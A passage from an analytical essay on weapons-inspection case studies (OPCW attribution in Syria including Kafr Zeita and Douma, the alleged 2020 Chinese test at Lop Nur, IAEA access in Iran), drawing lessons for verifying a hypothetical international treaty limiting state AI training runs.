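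Inspectors of AI would also have less time. Iraq's nuclear industry was too run-down to achieve much in the two or three months that the IAEA wanted, but B could finish a very large training run in that time.

The world learned who was right about Iraq because foreign armies captured its archives and scientists. State B has nuclear weapons, so an invasion is hardly conceivable, and other governments might never find out whether the inspectors had judged it correctly. Iraq could also dig up pieces of bombs it had destroyed twelve years earlier, but B would have nothing comparable to show if it deleted a banned model to comply with the treaty.

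## Syria: naming the user of chemical weapons against Russian opposition

In Syria, inspectors had to establish who was carrying out chemical attacks. The main suspect, President Bashar al-Assad's government, denied using chemical weapons, and Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, defended it there. After Assad fled to Russia in December 2024, the new government let the inspectors in, so they can now compare some of their earlier conclusions with the weapons and papers he left behind.

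### Three bodies with different powers

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. A UN team was already in the city to investigate earlier reports. It confirmed that someone had used chemical weapons, but its mandate, as usually read, did not allow it to say who. al-bab's *Syria, Russia and the politics of chemical weapons*, by the journalist Brian Whitaker, describes how Russia's foreign ministry suggested that rebels had staged the attack, citing videos of the victims that seemed to have appeared online beforehand. The videos seemed to predate the attack because YouTube had stamped them with the time in California, ten hours behind Syria.

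Russia also helped disarm Assad. With the United States threatening air strikes, it and Russia pressed Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other states then helped remove and destroy about 1,300 tons of chemical agents. But in April 2014 reports began of new attacks, many of them involving chlorine. States don't have to declare chlorine, because it has many civilian uses, but the Convention forbids using it as a weapon.

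Three international bodies investigated these attacks, each with different powers.

| Body | Who set it up | Its question | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | The OPCW's director-general, in 2014 | Did someone use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Its work continues |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW | The Security Council, in 2015 | Who did it? | Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017 |
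| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) | A majority of OPCW members, in June 2018 | Who did it, in confirmed cases that the Joint Mechanism had not reported on? | Its work continues |

The Joint Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State for two (Meier 2018, *Chemical Weapons Attacks*). Russia, Syria and Iran called its reports biased. Russia proposed a different body with a mandate beyond Syria, but Western states did not support it. After the veto, inspectors could still confirm that an attack had happened, but no international body had a mandate to name the attacker.

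### A vote that got around the veto

In May 2018, two months after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Britain, the British government asked for a special session of the OPCW's members. It wanted the OPCW to be able to name those responsible for chemical attacks. On 27 June the members agreed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so it passed with 77 percent. If abstentions had counted, it would have failed with 62 percent. OPCW members usually decide by consensus, and Meier notes that they had never made such a radical change by majority vote.

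The two sides disagreed about whether members had the right to do this. Supporters relied on Article VIII of the Convention, which makes the conference of members responsible for overseeing the treaty, promoting its purpose and reviewing compliance. They could also point to the Convention's annex on alleged use, which requires inspectors to report anything that might help identify a weapon's origin. The 2018 decision uses similar wording.

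Russia and its allies replied that the Convention nowhere authorises OPCW staff to name culprits. They argued that only a formal amendment, which any member can block by voting against it, could grant that power, and that attribution belonged to the Security Council. Supporters had a good textual case for tracing where a weapon came from, but a weaker one for naming the people who used it, which the Convention doesn't mention. No court has settled the matter.

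Meier welcomed the decision but warned that it could politicise the OPCW's staff. Under the Convention, the staff gather information for the member states to judge, and naming a perpetrator brings the staff much closer to judging. The vote also left enforcement with the Security Council, so Russia could no longer veto the investigation but could still veto any punishment. An AI treaty could avoid the legal argument over attribution by giving its inspectorate that power from the start, although great powers might then refuse to sign.

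The IIT began work in June 2019. By January 2026 it had blamed Syrian forces for six attacks and the Islamic State for one, according to *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026). The finding against the Islamic State doesn't rebut the charge of bias, because no government was defending that group.

### How the team investigated Kafr Zeita

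The IIT's fifth report (OPCW, 2026), published on 21 January 2026, concerns an attack on Kafr Zeita, a town north of the city of Hama, on the evening of 1 October 2016. A yellow gas cylinder landed above caves about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more, but nobody is known to have died.

The Fact-Finding Mission reported in January 2022 that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon there. The IIT took up the case in March 2024 and finished in December 2025. It reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and the results from 13 samples. It also consulted nine outside experts and specialists from three regions, none of whom had worked on the case before.

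The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which it explains as a sufficient and reliable body of information. International commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The team doesn't express it as a percentage. A lower standard suits a body that can't force anyone to hand over evidence, but it also makes the findings easier for the accused state to dispute.

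The IIT establishes facts and names those involved, but it is not a court and makes no final finding that a state has broken the Convention. OPCW members then decide on compliance, and prosecutors can use the evidence if they find a court with jurisdiction.

The team considered four broad explanations. An aircraft could have dropped the cylinder, or someone could have launched or released the gas from the ground. Rebels could have staged the scene in two ways: by releasing a chemical and planting a cylinder from an earlier attack, or by planting an empty commercial cylinder and filming people who pretended to be ill. Assad's government had argued that a gas attack on an open valley would be militarily pointless. In June 2024, the IIT invited the government to submit evidence but received nothing concrete.

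### Testing whether rebels had staged the attack

The OPCW had kept the cylinder since April 2017, so the team could take 12 new samples from it. Rust on the neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust on the body, which fits gas rushing out of the top. The team also commissioned research that identified a compound formed when chlorine reacts with the kind of paint on the cylinder. Laboratories found 21 times as much of this compound near the neck as on the body.

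The broken brass valve helped date the release. Chlorine gas removes zinc from the surface of brass and leaves red copper behind. Photographs from about 15 hours after the attack show a red-brown valve. In a laboratory, chlorine gas produced this colour within 30 minutes, while bleach turned brass black-green and hydrochloric acid made it only slightly brown.

Corrosion soon hides the colour. On a cylinder from a later attack, the colour was visible after less than 12 hours, but corrosion had covered it two weeks later. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have released its chlorine recently, and the team knew of no other chlorine attack nearby that the cylinder could have come from.

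These tests don't exclude somebody who brought a full cylinder to the valley and opened it there. The damage to the metal makes that unlikely. A ballistics expert calculated that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres a second. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from a height h lands at a speed of:

√(2gh), where g = 9.8 metres per second squared

The valley is at most 30 metres deep, so a cylinder pushed off the ridge would land at about 24 metres a second. To reach 120 metres a second, it would have to fall more than 700 metres or already be moving fast when it was dropped. A second expert simulated over 40,000 trajectories and found that the damage fitted a drop from a helicopter at 550 metres or higher, or from a plane flying unusually low and slowly. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter.

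The weapon's design also counts against staging. The cylinder was fitted into a metal frame with fins, a design that investigators had not seen before but that Syrian forces later used repeatedly. Rebels who wanted to blame the government would probably have copied a design it was already known to use.

### From the helicopter to its operator

The evidence about who flew the helicopter is weaker. The team listed 13 airbases within range. Rebels held six and had no known helicopters or planes, and a seventh was too close to the front. Satellite pictures showed the right type of helicopter at four of the other six. Witnesses, including at least five people whose job was to watch for aircraft, pointed to Hama Airbase, where an elite army unit called the Tiger Forces controlled several of these helicopters.

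The OPCW report also lists gaps in its evidence. Russia was flying the same type of helicopter in Syria and shared control of the airspace, although the team found no sign that this one was Russian. The team could not authenticate recordings said to be of the pilot talking to the base. It never visited the valley, because Assad's government had kept it out of Syria and security problems later kept it away from the town.

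The largest gap is in the base's flight records, which the new Syrian authorities handed over in September 2025. They show no such helicopter taking off at the right time. The team's experts thought Syrian officers might have left a chemical mission out of the records to keep it secret. That is plausible, but a matching entry would have been strong evidence against Assad's forces, so its absence must count at least slightly in their favour.

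How much the lack of a matching flight weakens the team's conclusion depends on how often officers left chemical missions out of the records. Suppose the team was 95 percent sure before it saw the records, and that the records would show no matching flight if its conclusion was wrong. The team should now be about 94 percent sure if officers omitted nine in ten chemical missions, and about 90 percent sure if they omitted only half.

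Several findings together can also be less certain than each one alone. Suppose the team was 95 percent sure of each of five findings, given the ones before it: that the cylinder released chlorine, that it fell from an aircraft, that the aircraft was a helicopter, that the helicopter came from Hama, and that the Tiger Forces controlled it. The team would be only 77 percent sure of all five. An error about the airbase would matter to a government that wants to punish a particular commander, but not to one that only wants to know whether Syrian forces were responsible.

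### The dissent over Douma

The most bitter dispute concerns Douma, a besieged rebel-held town near Damascus, where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government targets without waiting for the inspectors. The three governments therefore had a strong interest in the inspectors finding that the attack was real.

In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Two inspectors who had been involved objected to how the OPCW reached this conclusion.

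Ian Henderson had studied the two gas cylinders in Douma. One lay on a bed below a damaged roof, and the other on a balcony over a hole in the floor. Henderson thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. His paper leaked in May 2019.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked at the OPCW for more than 16 years, drafted the mission's first report. Whelan (2026) complains mainly about what the final report left out. In June 2018 he and two colleagues consulted toxicologists from the German military. Maté (2026), a journalist who has long supported the dissenters, reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that the Germans concluded chlorine had not killed the victims. Many had apparently collapsed at once, in piles in the middle of rooms, and foamed heavily at the mouth and nose. Chlorine normally gives people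 time to try to escape. The final report mentioned neither this opinion nor the meeting.

Whelan also says that samples from the scene contained no more of certain chlorinated chemicals than one would expect in the natural environment, and that the report should have included this finding. He presents this as a complaint about scientific bias, not as proof that no attack took place. He wrote to the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, and asked for a meeting. The official who would have decided whether to grant it had been France's representative at the OPCW when France joined the missile strikes. Whelan later learned that this official had told two colleagues, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person."

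### The OPCW's reply

al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is hostile to the dissenters, gives the other side. The OPCW held back parts of Whelan's draft because important questions were still open, and it says that he and other drafters accepted the shorter interim report in writing. The mission worked on for months after Whelan had left, and its final report dealt with most of the missing material. The OPCW set Henderson's paper aside because it concerned responsibility for the attack, which was outside the mission's mandate, and told him to send it to the new IIT.

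This last answer is not very convincing, because whether the cylinders fell from the air helps to show both who was responsible and whether there was an attack at all.

After the leak, the OPCW opened an inquiry that interviewed 29 people. Henderson declined to be interviewed, and Whelan answered with questions about the procedure. In February 2020 the inquiry accused both men of deliberately breaching confidentiality, although it didn't find enough evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's paper. Arias told member states that the two were not whistleblowers but "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and that they had known only part of the investigation. The Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW’s attacks on Douma whistleblowers* objects that the inquiry did not specifically address the charge that officials had kept evidence out of the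 published reports.

The OPCW had good reasons for secrecy, because witnesses could face reprisals and hostile governments could misuse its data. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian agents trying to hack its wireless network from a nearby car park. The next day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal poisoning that mentioned traces of a chemical called BZ. He suggested that BZ, which Western armies had used, was the real poison. The OPCW had put BZ into a control sample to check the laboratories' work, but it took a few days to explain this publicly.

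### Which objections have answers

In a fuller account of Douma in January 2023, the IIT concluded that at least one helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces had dropped both cylinders. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the finding rested on 70 samples, 66 interviews, satellite images and tests of the munitions. The team also examined theories that rebels had planted the cylinders and bodies, or that gas had escaped from a nearby warehouse, but could not substantiate them. Syria and Russia did not cooperate with the investigation.

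This largely answers Henderson, because the team tested how the cylinders had arrived and reached the opposite conclusion with more evidence. It only partly answers the Germans. The IIT consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine, which might explain why people collapsed before they could escape. But Maté argues that this toxicologist assessed only witnesses' accounts and didn't address the foam visible in videos of the dead. The OPCW has never publicly explained why it rejected the Germans' opinion or left it out.

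To test Whelan's point about the samples, chemists would need to measure samples from beside the cylinders and compare them with others from elsewhere in the town. The Kafr Zeita team made a similar comparison when it measured the neck and body of one cylinder, but that result doesn't show what the levels were in Douma.

In late 2025 a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the OPCW had treated Whelan unfairly, and awarded him 20,000 euros. The ruling covered the disciplinary procedure and did not address what had happened in Douma. During the case, the OPCW complained that Whelan's letters contained confidential information from toxicologists that was not in the final report. Maté calls this an admission that the OPCW buried evidence. The complaint confirms that the OPCW left out the toxicologists' opinion, but not that it did so to deceive anyone.

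The evidence still favours the IIT's conclusion. Anyone who argues that the attack was staged has to explain how 43 people died and how rebels arranged their bodies without leaving evidence that investigators could find. A mistaken judgment about how quickly chlorine kills at very high concentrations seems more likely. But the OPCW made its finding easier to attack by not publishing the Germans' view with its reasons for disagreeing. If it had, the public would have learned little from the later leak. The Kafr Zeita team did better by disclosing the flight records that did not support its conclusion.

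### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

Assad's government had declared 26 places connected with its chemical weapons. The OPCW has since learned of more than 100 others that may have been involved. Its staff had doubted the declaration since 2014. According to Abdulghany, Syria had amended it 20 times by October 2024, and OPCW staff had documented 26 problems with it. Al-bab reported that 19 of these problems were still open in May 2026.

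The OPCW re-established a permanent presence in Damascus in October 2025. Its *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) records that former weapons experts told OPCW staff more about what Assad's government had hidden. By June 2026, Syria had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

In May 2026 inspectors found over 70 undeclared rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. They also found hexamine, an additive that earlier investigators had treated as a chemical signature of the government's sarin. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the rockets were the type used at Ghouta in 2013 and that the bombs matched those from two attacks in 2017. In August the OPCW watched Syria destroy 42 of the bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical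 weapons there since 2014. Ibrahim's (2026) *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* reports that OPCW staff found more suspected equipment in early November.

The discovery confirms that Assad's declaration was false and that OPCW staff were right not to accept it. It also strengthens the case that his forces carried out the sarin attacks, because they had the right rockets, bombs and ingredients. But an American diplomat described the rockets and bombs as empty, and owning them doesn't show who fired others like them. Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, notes that prosecutors must still link particular officials to particular attacks. The documents may help them do so.

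The cache has little bearing on Douma because it belonged to a sarin programme, while the weapon in Douma was chlorine in commercial cylinders. Assad's lies about sarin make his denials about chlorine harder to believe, but they don't show whether the German toxicologists were right.

Syria's new leaders also benefit from the discoveries. They fought Assad, and cooperation helps them get sanctions lifted and secure money for reconstruction. In Iraq, the search after the invasion was especially convincing because its result embarrassed the government that had ordered it. The Syrian cache benefits the government that helped find it, so it matters that OPCW staff were there and could take their own samples. The flight records from Hama also offer some reassurance, because if the new authorities had been forging evidence against Assad, they would probably have added the missing helicopter.

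Inspectors may never learn everything about Syria's chemical weapons. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March 2026 during the war with Iran. Syria's own envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

### Whether any government changed its mind

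The governments most involved hardly changed their positions. The United States, Britain and France blamed Assad before the inspectors did. The United States attacked Syria in 2017 without waiting for the inspectors' findings, and all three did the same in 2018. Russia defended Assad until he fell and has continued to criticize the OPCW since.

When the Security Council discussed the cache in June 2026, Russia's delegate said the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and told its supporters to "cool their ardour". The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* also records China's view that the Council should soon close the matter so Syria could spend its resources on rebuilding. France thought inspectors were only beginning to uncover the programme.

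Russia was more supportive of the inspectors' work with Syria's new government. In July the OPCW's Executive Council agreed by consensus to restore the rights that Syria had lost in 2021. In September Russia welcomed that decision and praised Damascus for cooperating with the inspectors, but accused the OPCW of politicising the issue for more than ten years (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Russia could therefore accept the inspectors' current work without admitting that they had been right about Assad.

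The views of the less committed governments are harder to determine. The IIT published its first findings in April 2020, and a year later OPCW members voted to suspend Syria's rights.

| Decision | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the power to name perpetrators, 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| Suspend Syria's rights, 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 |

Nine fewer states voted against, and eight more abstained. This is consistent with some governments finding Syria harder to defend after the IIT had named it. But the two votes were on different questions, and some states took part in only one, so the totals don't prove that any government changed its mind. The IIT's findings gave members a basis for punishing Syria inside the OPCW, where Russia had no veto, but did not make Assad admit anything or give up his hidden weapons.

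Russia can also object to how this work is funded. By March 2026, the OPCW's trust fund for Syria had received 64 million euros in contributions and pledges from the European Union and 28 countries, most of them European. Neither Russia nor China is among them.

### An attack leaves more evidence than a training run

The Kafr Zeita team had a cylinder, injured people and witnesses. If State B secretly trains an AI model, it may leave no evidence outside its own data centre. Attribution in Syria is therefore a better guide to identifying B as the user of the model, for example in an attack on another country's computers, than to detecting the training. Even in such a case, an attacker could copy another group's code and methods much more easily than rebels could have imitated the corrosion and impact damage on the cylinder.

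Syria's false declaration is closer to what A accuses B of. OPCW staff noticed early that Syria's figures and explanations were inconsistent, but they could not find the missing weapons without free access. An AI inspectorate might similarly learn from factory records that chips were missing, but be able to say only that B's declaration was incomplete.

Having chlorine or AI chips doesn't prove how someone has used them. Investigators could tell from the cylinder how the chlorine had been used, but a chip would keep no such trace.

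The delays would matter more for AI. The IIT named the Kafr Zeita attackers more than nine years after the attack, and inspectors found the undeclared rockets almost thirteen years after Ghouta. Such findings can still help convict someone, but AI advances so quickly that a finding nine years late could no longer limit the harm from B's model.

An inspectorate can at least preserve evidence for later investigations. The OPCW kept a damaged cylinder for seven years, and the IIT then examined it with a method that chemists had since developed. Inspectors could also keep fingerprints of B's training data and signed records from its chips, and re-examine them when better methods became available. They would have to start collecting this evidence before anyone made an accusation.

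## China and Iran: when the evidence does not decide

Investigators eventually got into the weapons sites and archives in Iraq and Syria, but nobody has done so in two disputes that are still open. The United States says China secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020, and China denies it. Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites in two wars since June 2025, and Iran denies that it wants a bomb. The nuclear test-ban organisation was monitoring China, but its instruments could not identify an explosion as small as the alleged test. The IAEA was monitoring Iran, where its inspectors could weigh uranium but could not establish what the country's leaders meant to do with it.

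### A tremor near Lop Nur

In Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, trying to conceal it, and preparing tests with the force of hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had never before directly accused China of violating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which both countries signed in 1996 but have not ratified. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned any such test.

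The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs most of its planned monitoring network. Its head, Robert Floyd, responded the same day that the network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, and that it had detected nothing consistent with a test on the date of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this as full proof that the charge was "completely groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026)). Li left out the 500-tonne threshold, which made the CTBTO's statement sound much stronger than it was.

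On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at 9:18 Greenwich time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The same day the CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the threshold, and the data alone could not show what had caused them.

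Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd first reported no events and then two. The statements are compatible, because a tremor can be too small to recognise as a test. The Americans also seem to have named only the day at first, so Floyd may not have known which tremor they meant. But if he had said on 6 February that the network records many small tremors of unknown cause, Li would have found it harder to use his words.

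NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, independently found a small signal from the region at 9:18. Its compression waves were strong relative to its sideways-shaking waves, which is typical of explosions, but natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. According to Liang, NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the charge. Stronger signals are easier to classify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site resembled earlier earthquakes there more than earlier nuclear tests.

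Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that two tremors in quick succession can come from an explosion and the collapse of the cavity it leaves, or from earthquakes. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. If the coordinates were accurate, they would rule out a collapse and make a test at Lop Nur very unlikely. But NORSAR warns that nobody can determine the location precisely, so the coordinates are only modest evidence against the American account.

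Even a proven explosion might not be nuclear, since chemical explosives shake the ground too. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate the kind of hidden nuclear test it accuses China of conducting (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Radioactive particles or gases would be direct evidence of a nuclear blast, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any.

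The strength of the seismic evidence also depends on how American analysts arrived at this date. If an informant had named the day and hour before anyone checked the recordings, a matching tremor would be impressive. If analysts had searched years of recordings for anything that looked like an explosion, they would probably have found something by chance. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) shows how many small events there are to choose from. Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data for a large area around Lop Nur, looking for signals that resembled earlier events there. This produced 30 candidates, while the CTBTO's standard bulletin listed one. No analyst has reviewed the candidates yet, and their timing suggests that most were mining or other industrial work. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the public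 seismic readings.

Satellite images did not help much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. But Lop Nur is large, and China could have used another part of it or left no trace visible in satellite images.

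### How much a cavity can hide

DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. According to Liang, the largest reduction on record was in a salt dome, where an explosion looked 70 times smaller than it was. In a 2012 report, the US National Academy of Sciences expected a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for long cavities similar to tunnels.

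NORSAR estimated that the tremor matched an ordinary underground explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes. Multiplying this by the decoupling factor gives the size of the blast that China could have hidden:

| Where the blast took place | Decoupling factor | Possible size in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| In contact with the rock | 1 | 3 to 15 |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 | 15 to 150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 60 to 600 |
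| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 to 1,050 |

Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang writes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock, which makes the lower decoupling factors more plausible. The factor affects the estimated yield, which matters because the National Academy thought tests under 100 tons were useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield weapons, while larger ones could help improve warhead designs. The same tremor is therefore consistent with an earthquake, a mining blast, a safety test or work on a new warhead.

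Hiding a larger explosion also requires a larger underground cavity. Kitov estimates a radius of about 20 metres for a 1,000-tonne blast. If the volume grows in proportion to the blast, hiding 600 tonnes would mean excavating about 20,000 cubic metres, enough to fill eight Olympic swimming pools. China could have finished digging before the first satellite picture, but it would still have had to dispose of the rock. Kitov adds that vaporised material may leak to the surface through cracks in hard rock, which may reveal a blast that seismometers miss.

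The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but the network can reliably identify only those above about 500 tonnes. Better methods may narrow this gap. Liang cites an estimate that comparing new recordings with those of past tests could reveal explosions of a few tons at known test sites. The monitored state can also widen the gap by blocking access to data. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an American report in 2020 accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to data from sensors on its territory.

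### Why nobody could go and look

The CTBTO can't send inspectors to Lop Nur until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them have not ratified, including the United States, which made the accusation, and China, the accused.

If the treaty were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification or request an inspection, using the network's data, its own national technical means, or both. An inspection would need votes in favour from at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members, so 22 members could stop it by abstaining. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, which would take 39 votes on a council of 51. China would find it much easier to persuade 22 governments to abstain than to persuade 39 to vote against an inspection.

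Even if the vote had succeeded, inspectors might have arrived too late and searched the wrong place. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not cover both of the CTBTO's coordinates, let alone the test site as well. Inspectors would look for argon-37, a radioactive gas created by underground nuclear blasts, which has a half-life of 35 days. Between the tremor and the accusation it would have halved almost 59 times, leaving about two billionths of a billionth of the original amount. Drilling might still find longer-lived debris if inspectors knew where to drill. Member states, not the inspectors, would make the final judgment on what had happened.

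Other proposals don't depend on the treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls for voluntary measures at the sites. Campaigners raised this idea in 2005, but some governments dismissed it as premature. The United States has also held quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal amid these doubts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). As of 9 October 2026, nobody had independently confirmed the American charge.

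### Iran: a violation, but no proof of a bomb

The IAEA knew far more about Iran than the CTBTO did about Lop Nur, because its inspectors regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, according to a later IAEA report cited in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Weapons usually need enrichment of about 90 percent. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms at 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten.

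On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. The resolution passed with 19 votes in favor, three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions. The main issue was Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared, mostly from work it had done by the early 2000s. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

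Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader had not revived the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. President Trump called that assessment wrong, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. During the war the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

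All three broadly agreed on how much uranium Iran had but disagreed about what Iran was doing with it, which an inspector at an enrichment plant could not observe.

### The inspectors shut out

Since the bombing, the IAEA has lost even the knowledge it had. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the attack began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows that 17 months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in a network of tunnels that the attackers bombed.

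A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. In June Grossi said inspections were "going to happen" and cited a framework deal that the United States and Iran had signed, but Tehran denied agreeing to inspections, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). In September Grossi told the board that he could not verify the status of Iran's declared facilities or their uranium. In November the agency called it "critical" to resume verification without further delay and urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

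At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran had not said what had become of its highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors have lost what they call continuity of knowledge about Iran's uranium. Seals, cameras and regular visits let them vouch for material between measurements, and once that monitoring is interrupted they have to start again. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be working, but it left the attackers knowing less about the uranium. If Iran lets the inspectors back in, they can weigh whatever uranium it shows them, and they would have to explain any difference from 440.9 kilograms.

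A similar break in monitoring would do more lasting damage in an AI dispute, because returning inspectors could count the chips again but not the operations performed in their absence. Suppose State B's million declared chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, went unobserved for 524 days, as Iran's uranium had by 19 November. They could perform about 1.8 × 10^28 operations, enough for 180 training runs of 10^26 operations each.

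### Iran's charge of bias

Iran says the IAEA would pass secret information to the countries that attacked it (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*). It also resents that Grossi did not condemn the attacks more forcefully. State television says this silence has put the agency in a "credibility" crisis (Press TV's *Iran* (2026)). In September Iran called routine inspections while it was under attack "irrational" and "materially impracticable" (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)). Its envoy, Reza Najafi, told the November meeting that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)).

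Grossi replies that Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, and he repeated this to the Security Council in October (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). He has also said diplomacy works better than force. Responding in June 2025 to the charge that his report had prepared the way for war, he said the report could hardly justify military action, which was a political decision.

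Iran has not publicly proved that inspectors leaked anything, and the Jerusalem Post notes that it began restricting them in 2021, long before the bombing. But its fear that inspections could help an attacker isn't absurd, since the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The IAEA's reports on Iran also go to the agency's member states, including the United States, and the confidential report of November 2026 reached Reuters the day it came out, so even an honest inspector can help an attacker just by reporting to the members. The United States made matters worse by offering a reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which Iran cites as a reason to keep inspectors out, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

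The four Western governments quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspections. That doesn't answer Iran's objection that whatever it reveals may be bombed. State B would have the same worry about every data centre it declared. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement describes this problem, and neutral staff do not solve it as long as their reports reach a government willing to attack.

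### Who gets to use "we cannot tell"

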